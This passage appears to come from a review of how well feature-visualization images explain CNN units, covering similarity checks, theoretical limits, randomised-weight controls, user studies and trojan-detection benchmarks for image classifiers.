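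A synthesised image can also score low because it shows only the features that activate the unit. Cat photographs may share carpets and sofas, whose activations contribute to the same-class baseline, so an image that correctly left them out would lose some similarity. The comparison also matches activations position by position, so an ear at the top left doesn't match one at the bottom right. Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing would show whether a synthesised image activates the right channels in the wrong places.

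The scores are also less certain for some layers than for others. If the two baselines differ by only 0.02, an error of 0.005 in a correlation changes the score by 0.25. Geirhos and colleagues left out layers where the difference was below 0.01 and smoothed the remaining scores across neighbouring layers.

Passing the check would not make an image trustworthy. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a dataset where every cow stands on grass. A realistic synthesised cow on grass would pass, even though the unit responds only to the grass. A model metamer, which reproduces a photograph's activations but looks completely different to people, could also score well in the layers it matches.

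Geirhos and colleagues ran the check on only one network, one synthesis method and class units. They say other networks might give different results, and they recommend the check for every new method.

### An image that starts as a photograph

Few researchers seem to have followed that recommendation. Görgün and colleagues made a related comparison when they evaluated VITAL, which matches the activations of real photographs. They plotted activations from the layer before the output for five dog breeds. Images from the Fourier searches clustered together, far from any photograph, while VITAL's images fell in the middle of the photographs of the right breed. But the plot covers only one layer, close to one that VITAL matches directly. VITAL also ignores positions when it matches activations, so its images might still score low on a position-by-position check.

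Hamblin and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Accentuation*, did run the check on a new method. They start from a photograph *x*₀ instead of noise, and change it to raise a unit's activation *a* while keeping the activations of an early layer *f*ₗ close to their original values:

$$\max_x\; a(\tau(x)) - \lambda\,\|f_\ell(\tau(x)) - f_\ell(\tau(x_0))\|$$

The transformation τ, a random crop with added noise, is the same for both pictures. The search adjusts Fourier coefficients, and λ sets how closely the result must follow the original.

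Penalising pixel differences instead produced faint patterns all over the picture. Hamblin and colleagues explain that a pixel penalty treats faint stripes much like a small, even change in brightness, but the network's early edge detectors respond far more to the stripes. Keeping the early activations close therefore suppresses the stripes, but it could also suppress a faint pattern that the classifier uses.

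For the check, Hamblin and colleagues altered 1,751 correctly classified photographs from 50 classes, each towards its own class. They used Pearson correlation, which compares the activations themselves instead of their ranks, and did not compare any altered image with its own starting photograph. With a moderate λ, the altered images resembled other photographs of the class more than those photographs resembled each other. Hamblin and colleagues call these images "super-natural".

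A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose the activations for each photograph are *c* + *u*, where *c* is common to the class and *u* is particular to that photograph, with equal variance and no correlation between them. Two photographs then have a correlation of 0.5. If the search doubles *c* in one of them, its correlation with the other rises to

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{5}\,\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.63$$

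A synthesised image may therefore score higher than real photographs only because the search has exaggerated what is typical of the class, possibly including a typical background.

Starting from a photograph also makes the check much easier to pass, because the image is an ordinary member of the class before the first step and a very large λ would keep it almost unchanged. The search with λ = 0 is more informative. It also started from photographs, but its activations drifted towards those of conventional synthesised images, so the penalty, and not just the starting point, kept the processing natural.

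These results apply to photographs that already show the target class. When Hamblin and colleagues altered a picture of an iguana towards "school bus", the search added features of a bus, although the network had detected none in the original. They therefore suggest masking parts of the result based on how much each area of the original photograph activates the unit. They also warn that revealing a misleading feature may require changing the photograph more than their penalty allows.

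### Two functions with the same extremes

Geirhos and colleagues also ask what a viewer could predict from a perfect search. They assume that the search finds the inputs with the lowest and highest activations, and that the viewer also knows both values. The viewer then has to predict the activation for a new image.

Consider two units that respond to the amount of feather texture in a picture, from 0 to 1:

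| Amount of feather texture | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation of unit A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Activation of unit B | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On a graph, A is flat and then rises, while B rises and then stays flat. Both have their minimum at 0 and reach their maximum at 1, but at 0.5 they differ by the whole range. B also reaches its maximum elsewhere, but tilting the flat parts slightly would give each function a single minimum and a single maximum while barely changing the gap. The same synthesised image could therefore represent a unit that responds strongly only when feathers fill the picture or one that responds strongly to just a few.

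A viewer who always guesses halfway between the minimum and maximum is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that for many kinds of function, no way of using the extremes can guarantee anything better. Their results cover ten classes of function:

| What the viewer knows about the function | Can the extremes predict other values? | Can they predict which extreme a value is closer to? |
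|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a neural network trained to minimise average error | No | No |
| It cannot change faster than a known rate *L* | No | Only if *L* is small |
| It consists of linear pieces | No | No |
| It only rises or only falls | No | No |
| It is convex (it never bends downwards) | No | No |
| It is linear plus a constant, with several inputs | No | No |
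| It is linear plus a constant, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

"No" means that for almost every function in the class, another function in the class has the same extremes but different values elsewhere. For convex functions, the guaranteed error might fall from half the range to a quarter of it, but no further.

The result for linear functions with several inputs differs from the earlier examples, in which the best picture was proportional to the classifier's weights, because the search has different limits. Geirhos and colleagues let each input vary between 0 and 1, so an input with any positive weight goes to 1. A classifier with weights 0.5 and 20 therefore reaches its maximum and minimum at the same inputs as one with weights 20 and 0.5. If the search instead fixed the input's norm, the best inputs would differ and show which weight is larger. Geirhos and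 colleagues acknowledge that a regulariser could make linear functions predictable in this way.

The theorem also does not show how often trained networks contain such misleading pairs of units. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are simple functions that training could easily produce, but they leave open how often it does. They also say that their argument extends to the photographs that activate a unit most. No finite set of measurements determines a completely unknown function, so the same standard would rule out most experiments on networks.

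That standard is too strict for exploration. A researcher who sees feathers in a synthesised image can form a hypothesis and test it on photographs with different amounts of feather texture. If the hypothesis is wrong, the researcher has wasted only one experiment. Geirhos and colleagues recommend synthesised images for finding hypotheses, not for confirming them. The strict standard is appropriate when someone wants to rely on the image alone, for example to approve a model from another company, because whoever controls a model can change its synthesised images without changing how it behaves on ordinary photographs.

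The theory suggests that units closer to linear should be easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units, using earlier data on how well people could interpret each one. Units tended to be easier to interpret if the gradient changed direction less during the first steps of a search (a correlation of −0.36 between change in direction and interpretability). But the straightness of the whole search was almost uncorrelated with interpretability (0.02), so Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

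### Removing the pattern and measuring again

The processing check compares whole images, but a researcher can also test a single artefact. To test fine stripes, the researcher filters out the high frequencies and measures the activation again. If the activation hardly changes, it barely depended on the stripes in that image, and they may be left over from the starting noise or the decoder. If it falls sharply, the stripes helped to activate the unit, though they may still have no role in ordinary classification.

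The linear classifier with weights of 0.5 for the coarse pattern and 20 for the fine one shows why the test also needs real pictures. Its highest-scoring picture with a norm of 2 scores about 40, but only 0.025 without the fine pattern. Setting the fine pattern in real pictures to its average value lowers the classifier's accuracy from 87% to 69%, so the classifier also relies on the pattern in ordinary use. If the accuracy had stayed the same, the pattern would have mattered only at the unnatural strength produced by the search. A fall in accuracy still doesn't prove that the pattern is evidence about the class, because removing the heartbeat disturbance in the earlier example also lowered accuracy.

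Filtering can also damage other parts of the image, for example by softening the outline of an ear. A useful control is to remove the same amount of contrast from another range of frequencies. If both filters lower the activation equally, the result isn't evidence that the activation depends on the fine stripes in particular.

Published results of this test on synthesised images seem to be rare. The comparison of colour and greyscale images for the brain's face area did not include the test.

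After the filtering, a network may also reach a similar final activation through different intermediate activations, so the earlier layers are worth comparing too. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) compares them for methods that mark the important parts of a photograph. In the early layers of a 50-layer ResNet, the squared differences in activation fell within a narrow range, which can hide differences between methods. A small squared difference in those layers is therefore weak evidence that filtering left the processing unchanged.

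### Showing the image to other networks

Another test is to show the image to a second network, as Görgün and colleagues did with CLIP for several classifiers. Besides the ResNet results described earlier, they report these:

| Classifier and method | Assigned to the intended class by the classifier | Recognised by CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, MACO | 66.1% | 7.2% |
| ConvNeXt, VITAL | 99.97% | 63.5% |
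| DenseNet121, DeepInversion | 100% | 10.0% |
| DenseNet121, VITAL | 99.9% | 58.7% |
| ViT-L-16, MACO | 44.3% | 3.9% |
| ViT-L-16, VITAL | 99.8% | 68.2% |

DenseNet121 classified every DeepInversion image as intended, but CLIP recognised only one in ten. The images may contain patterns that only DenseNet121 responds to, or they may lack something that CLIP relies on, such as a clear overall shape. The images could be tested on a second DenseNet121, trained on the same photographs from different starting weights. If that network failed to recognise them, the patterns would probably be specific to the first network. If it succeeded, the patterns could be non-robust features or effects of the shared architecture.

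High recognition by CLIP does not measure accuracy either, because a synthesised image can be more typical of its class than most photographs are. CLIP recognised 68.2% of VITAL's images for ViT-L-16, but only 64.8% of the real photographs in the same comparison.

These figures also describe whole images, so a network might classify an image as a dog without using the stripes across it. To test the stripes alone, a researcher could subtract the filtered image from the original and add the difference to unrelated photographs. If this raises the dog logit in other networks, the stripes themselves contain something those networks use to identify dogs.

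### Repeating the search with random weights

The untrained copy of the network suggested earlier as a second reference for decoded images is also a useful control for a search. If the same grid appears with random weights, the architecture and the search are enough to produce it; if it doesn't, the learned weights probably contribute.

*A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation* (2016) shows that an untrained network can be used to synthesise textures. The researchers matched statistics of the activations in a VGG network with random weights. Matching only the lowest layer produced very local structure, and including higher layers organised it into larger patterns.

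*Randomness in Deconvolutional Networks for Visual Representation* (2017) cites an earlier proof that some combinations of convolution and pooling respond more strongly to certain frequencies, even with random weights. Stripes of a particular width can therefore appear in a synthesised image when the network has learned nothing about stripes.

Researchers can also randomise a trained network gradually, starting with the last layers. *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (2019) does this for a method that marks important areas of a photograph. As more layers became random, the marked areas spread from the relevant object to other objects and strongly textured regions, and then mostly disappeared. The method evidently could mark texture without the trained final layers, so a marked texture is weaker evidence of what the classifier learned about the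 class.

Hamblin and colleagues ran the same test on feature accentuation, using a photograph of a junco, a small bird. With the trained network, the picture changed towards the chosen bird species. With some layers randomised, it changed towards seemingly random targets, and with more layers randomised, it did not change at all. The chosen species therefore appeared because of the trained weights. The lack of change is harder to interpret, because Hamblin and colleagues kept λ at 0.1 throughout and found that the penalty increasingly outweighed the activation.

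The same problem can affect any search with random weights. An untrained network may have much smaller gradients, so the grid could be missing only because the search barely changed the image. Adjusting the step size and λ for each network, and trying several sets of random weights, would make a missing grid more informative. Another option is to shuffle the trained weights within each layer, which destroys most of what the network has learned but keeps the weights' overall sizes.

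## What people can predict and find with synthesised images

Randomising the weights may show that a stripe comes from the search, but not whether the stripe misleads anyone. A reader can dismiss a pattern that the network uses, such as the fine stripes of the linear classifier, or mistake a by-product of the method, such as an unnecessary second ostrich head, for something the network has learned. A reader can also trust a clean image from which a regulariser or generator has removed a pattern the network uses. People who learn to ignore fine noise as a by-product will also ignore it when the network depends on it.

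Ratings of how clear or realistic an image looks can't reveal any of these mistakes. Experiments are more useful when they give people a task with a right answer.

### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, asked people which of two photographs would activate a channel of Inception-V1 more. Out of 50,000 photographs, one was among those that activated the channel most and the other was among those that activated it least. As a guide, participants saw nine images with very high activations and nine with very low ones. These reference images were either photographs or images synthesised with the method from *Feature Visualization*. Some trials had no reference images.

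Ten people with experience of such networks took part in the main comparison, which covered 45 channels. They were right 82% of the time with synthesised images and 92% with photographs. Without reference images, they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. The synthesised images therefore helped, but people made more than twice as many mistakes with them as with photographs. People were also more confident in their correct answers when using photographs, and gave them about 3.7 seconds sooner on average.

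A second experiment had 23 participants, 13 of them without experience of such networks, and covered 80 channels. Borowski and colleagues varied the number of reference images:

| Reference images | Synthesised | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| One with a high activation | 64% | 73% |
| Nine with high and nine with low activations | 72% | 91% |

Experts did no better than non-experts. In the first experiment, accuracy was not significantly higher for nine channels that the researchers had chosen because their images looked easy to interpret. With so few people and channels, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. But the result doesn't support the suspicion that published galleries work only because researchers pick the best examples.

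Participants disagreed about how well the synthesised images explained the photographs. Their average rating was neutral, and a few called the images exhausting to understand.

One objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage as references because participants must choose between photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that this is the right test because explanations should mainly cover how a network treats natural images. A bigger weakness is that people can match photographs without knowing what the channel responds to. If every reference photograph shows a bird on a branch, a participant who wrongly thinks the channel responds to birds will still choose correctly.

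### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

Much of the same team then designed a task in which this confusion can lead to the wrong answer. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, made two copies of photographs that strongly activate a channel and covered a square of 90 by 90 pixels in each copy. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and where it left the activation highest in the other. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. Someone who thinks the channel responds to the bird will choose the copy with the bird uncovered, which is wrong if the activation depends on the branch.

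The team tested 18 channels of Inception-V1 with 250 online participants, 50 for each kind of reference image. They also worked out how well some simple rules would do without any information about the channel:

| Reference images or rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Synthesised images | 67% |
| Photographs | 66–67% |
| Five photographs and four synthesised images | 66–67% |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66–67% |
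| No reference images | 60% |
| Rule: leave the main object uncovered | 63% |
| Rule: cover the area with less variation | 63% |

The paper's abstract gives 68% for synthesised images. Two other rules, based on the centre of the picture and on where people tend to look, did worse. Zimmermann and colleagues found that participants did significantly worse without reference images than with any of the four kinds, but found no significant differences among the four. With synthesised images, people scored only 7 percentage points higher than they did without help, and only 4 points higher than the best simple rules.

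These results count against the main argument for synthesised images, that they separate causes from things that merely appear alongside them. If people could see this separation, synthesised images should have helped them predict more accurately than photographs did how covering part of an image would change the response, but they did not.

However, the four kinds of reference image could contain different amounts of information and still produce equal scores. The blurred photographs pointed directly to the most important patch, yet they gave no advantage. Perhaps many of these questions were too hard for any reference image to help much. The two authors who designed the task scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants when they did it themselves. Accuracy was close to chance or slightly above for most channels, and it tended to be higher when the two squares had very different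 effects on the activation.

Participants who saw synthesised images also agreed relatively little with each other on individual questions. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that people are more used to photographs and so pick up the same information from them. If so, a synthesised image may contain the right feature and still fail as an explanation because viewers notice different things in it.

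### Larger and newer networks

Inception-V1 dates from 2014, and later networks might have units that are easier to understand. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the task of choosing between two photographs for units from nine networks. The networks ranged in size from Inception-V1, with 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million. Some had learned from about a million photographs and others from 400 million. More than 1,900 people took part, and 76,000 of their answers passed the quality checks.

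With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. No newer network was easier to understand than Inception-V1, and the newest designs seemed slightly harder. Synthesised images were less helpful than photographs for all seven networks tested with both. Zimmermann and colleagues left the two vision transformers out of the tests with synthesised images because the usual search produced incoherent images for them. An adapted method produced clearer images, but it added so much random noise during the search that the researchers considered it little better than trying images at random.

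The study also compared two 50-layer ResNets, one trained to resist small changes to its input images. People did substantially better with synthesised images from this robust network. When they saw photographs, their performance mostly did not differ significantly between the two networks, so the gain probably came from clearer synthesised images rather than simpler units. This is fairly direct evidence that noise makes synthesised images less useful to people. But even for the robust network, photographs were far more helpful.

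The search settings may have made the synthesised images less helpful. To get varied images, Zimmermann and colleagues rewarded differences between them as strongly as they could while keeping every activation at least as high as for the best photograph. Such a reward can add unrelated details, which may have made some images misleading.

In these comparisons, one photograph activated the unit extremely strongly and the other extremely weakly. For two of the networks, the researchers also tried less extreme pairs. The stronger photograph came from the 99th percentile, so about 12,000 of the 1.2 million training photographs activated the unit more. Accuracy dropped almost to chance with synthesised images and also fell sharply with photographs. Geirhos and colleagues argue that two units can respond alike at their extremes and differ everywhere else. In practice, a person who has seen only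 extreme images can recognise other extreme images, but seems to learn little about how the unit responds to most photographs.

People also had little sense of when a synthesised image had helped them. When they saw photographs, their confident answers were right more often than their unconfident ones for almost every network, but with synthesised images this was true for at most two of the seven.

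User studies from 2025 and 2026 have not settled the question. The VITAL study found only small differences between methods when people predicted activations, and the EnergyDPS study collected ratings rather than predictions.

### Looking for associations that researchers planted

In the experiments so far, the researchers could measure a unit's activation but did not know in advance which feature caused it. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, solved this by planting the feature themselves. They gave a 50-layer ResNet further training on photographs, some of which they had altered or relabelled so that the network would associate a chosen trigger with the wrong class. Security researchers call such an association a trojan. There were twelve, of three types:

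| Type | Example | How often it works |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Adding a smiley to any picture makes the network answer "bullfrog" | 95.8% |
| Style | Giving a piggy bank the texture of jellybeans makes it answer "ruler" | 96.0% |
| Natural feature | A fork anywhere in a photograph makes it answer "cicada" | 30.8% |

The network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so someone who tested it in the usual way might not suspect anything.

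Casper and colleagues then used nine methods to synthesise images for each target class. For each method and each trojan, they made 100 images and kept the ten that scored best on the method's own measure. Participants saw these images and tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so random guesses would be right 12.5% of the time. A separate group of 100 people judged each method, and another 100 saw the images from all nine methods together.

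With the best single method, people found the trigger 49% of the time on average. Searches that used Fourier coefficients, as in *Feature Visualization*, did not convincingly help people find it, although people had found images from that method helpful for choosing between photographs. Finding an unexpected association is evidently harder than recognising a match. People who saw the images from all nine methods did best, but not by a statistically significant margin.

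No method worked for the style triggers. A style changes the texture of the whole picture, and viewers may mistake an odd texture in a synthesised image for another artefact. The images may also not have shown the style at all, and the survey results aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Casper and colleagues also had CLIP answer the questions, and people did better and more consistently than CLIP. Several researchers judge synthesis methods by whether CLIP recognises the images, which is therefore an imperfect substitute for testing whether people learn something from them.

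These tests are easier than ordinary debugging in some ways. Networks tend to learn planted associations very strongly, and the triggers were objects that most people would recognise. Participants also only had to pick the right answer from a list, which an engineer looking for an unknown fault doesn't have.

### Generators against pixel searches

The organisers then opened the benchmark to new methods, with the main challenge being to beat the 49% (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024, *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*). A team led by Yun set the new record by fine-tuning BigGAN, the image generator mentioned earlier, to produce patches that make the network choose the target class when pasted into other pictures. A method that refines images with a diffusion model came second, and a method that lists words came third (MIT CSAIL, *Challenges and Prizes*). Prototype Generation,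 which searches directly over pixels with only weak constraints, came last of the four.

The contrast was similar in the 2023 results, where methods based on BigGAN were among the best and Fourier searches among the worst. But another of the best methods used no generator trained on photographs. It adjusted the weights of a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position, instead of adjusting the pixels directly. This method and one of the Fourier searches were both designed to raise the same logits, so the way a search represents an image can make a large difference even without a learned prior.

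The objective matters too. Tagade and Rumbelow, who entered Prototype Generation, found that maximising a logit tends to hide planted triggers behind the ordinary features of the class. Suppose that the "cicada" logit rises by 10 for each unit of insect pattern in the picture and by 3 for each unit of fork. At a fixed norm, the fork's share of the best picture's squared norm is

$$\frac{3^2}{10^2 + 3^2} = \frac{9}{109} \approx 8\%$$

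A viewer would see an insect and find nothing wrong. The picture correctly shows what raises the logit most, but it barely shows the fault. Tagade and Rumbelow switched to a similarity-based objective, which reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

The two highest-ranked entries instead penalised patterns that look like the target class, so an image of an insect was no longer a good solution for "cicada". This penalty may explain their higher ranking as much as their generators do. A fairer comparison would add the same penalty to a search over pixels.

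The second challenge was to find four secret triggers by any means. These are the guesses that Casper and colleagues report for the competition:

| Entry | Lawn mower | Drum | Coho salmon | Punching bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| BigGAN patches | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
| List of words | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
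| Search refined by a diffusion model | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| Patches of real photographs | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

Prototype Generation did as well here as the diffusion-based method, although it had ranked lower when online participants judged the images. Its developers knew its usual artefacts and could run it as often as they liked. Perhaps the pixel images contained more information than untrained viewers could find in ten examples.

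Both entries that found all four triggers also compared the network with an ordinary one that had no planted associations. If both networks connect a drum with drumsticks but only one connects it with carrots, the carrot stands out. This comparison helps a great deal in a competition, but an engineer who suspects a fault in a real network may not have a clean copy.

Some wrong guesses may still correctly describe the network. It had probably learned from its training photographs to associate boxing gloves with punching bags. An image of boxing gloves would then be a faithful explanation, and the guess would be wrong only because the question was about the planted trigger.

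Casper and colleagues judged the diffusion-based entry the most realistic in the competition, but it produced an image of a basket when the trigger was a carrot. This method generates a caption from a rough synthesised pattern, then gives both to the diffusion model. Carnegie Mellon University's *SaTML CNN Interpretability Competition Submission* (2024) lists the captions, and one for the apple trigger is "someone holding a blue and green object in their hands". A wrong caption may lead the diffusion model to produce a convincing picture of the wrong thing.

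### When the visible object is not what works

Even if a viewer correctly names the object in a synthesised image, the network may be responding to something else in it. In their 2023 paper, Casper and colleagues warn that such an image may work through "hidden motifs" and that only further testing can show whether it does. One of their methods, SNAFUE, does part of this testing by taking synthesised patches that fool a network and searching 265,457 pieces of real pictures for those that produce the most similar activations. It then pastes the best candidates into photographs and tests whether the network's classification changes.

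They used SNAFUE on an 18-layer ResNet to look for real patches that would make the network mistake clothing for something in traffic, such as a cardigan for a fire engine. They tested ten real patches for each of 100 pairs of classes. The synthesised patches usually worked on more than half of the photographs, but only one of the 1,000 real patches did. Attacks between similar classes were easier, with 963 of the 5,000 best real patches working at least half the time.

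The gap could mean that much of the synthesised patches' effect came from fine patterns that no real object has. It could also mean that a synthesised patch can show a feature more strongly than a photograph can, or that the search missed better real patches. The filtering test for fine stripes would help distinguish these explanations. Without that test, a recognisable fire engine in a successful patch is weak evidence that the network responds to the fire engine's visible shape.

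### Telling the reader's mistakes apart

The experiments above did not measure separately how often people dismissed a real pattern, believed in a by-product or trusted an image that lacked the relevant pattern. A reader can also misunderstand the cause and still answer correctly. Suppose a unit responds to a fine texture on dogs' heads. A reader who dismisses the texture as noise, or sees a clean image without it, may conclude that the unit responds to the shape of the head. This reader would still correctly predict the effect of covering the head, because that removes both the shape and the texture. Believing in a by-product is more likely to cause a wrong answer, but so is not knowing what the unit responds to.

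Tests with planted triggers come closest to measuring misplaced trust, because the researchers know what a good image should show. But Casper and colleagues report how often people chose the right trigger, not why they missed it. Someone who saw no fork because the method left it out counts the same as someone who saw a distorted fork and failed to recognise it. Since every trigger was easy to recognise in its original form, the tests also provide little evidence about whether people dismiss faint patterns that matter.

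The test suggested earlier, which adds faint stripes to training photographs, could be extended to readers. Researchers would train two networks on the same photographs but add the stripes to one class for only one of them, and confirm that this network relies on them. Then they would synthesise images with and without a constraint on fine patterns, and ask people whether each network uses stripes, with "I can't tell" as a possible answer. If the search also happened to put similar stripes into images for the other network, each mistake would show up in a different place:

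| Does the network use stripes? | Are stripes visible in the image? | Wrong answer | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | "No" | Dismissing a real pattern |
| No | Yes | "Yes" | Believing in a by-product |
| Yes | No | "No" | Trusting a clean image |

A result where 70% of people say that the first network uses stripes is a success only if fewer people say so about the second network. If just as many do, they are only reporting that they can see stripes.
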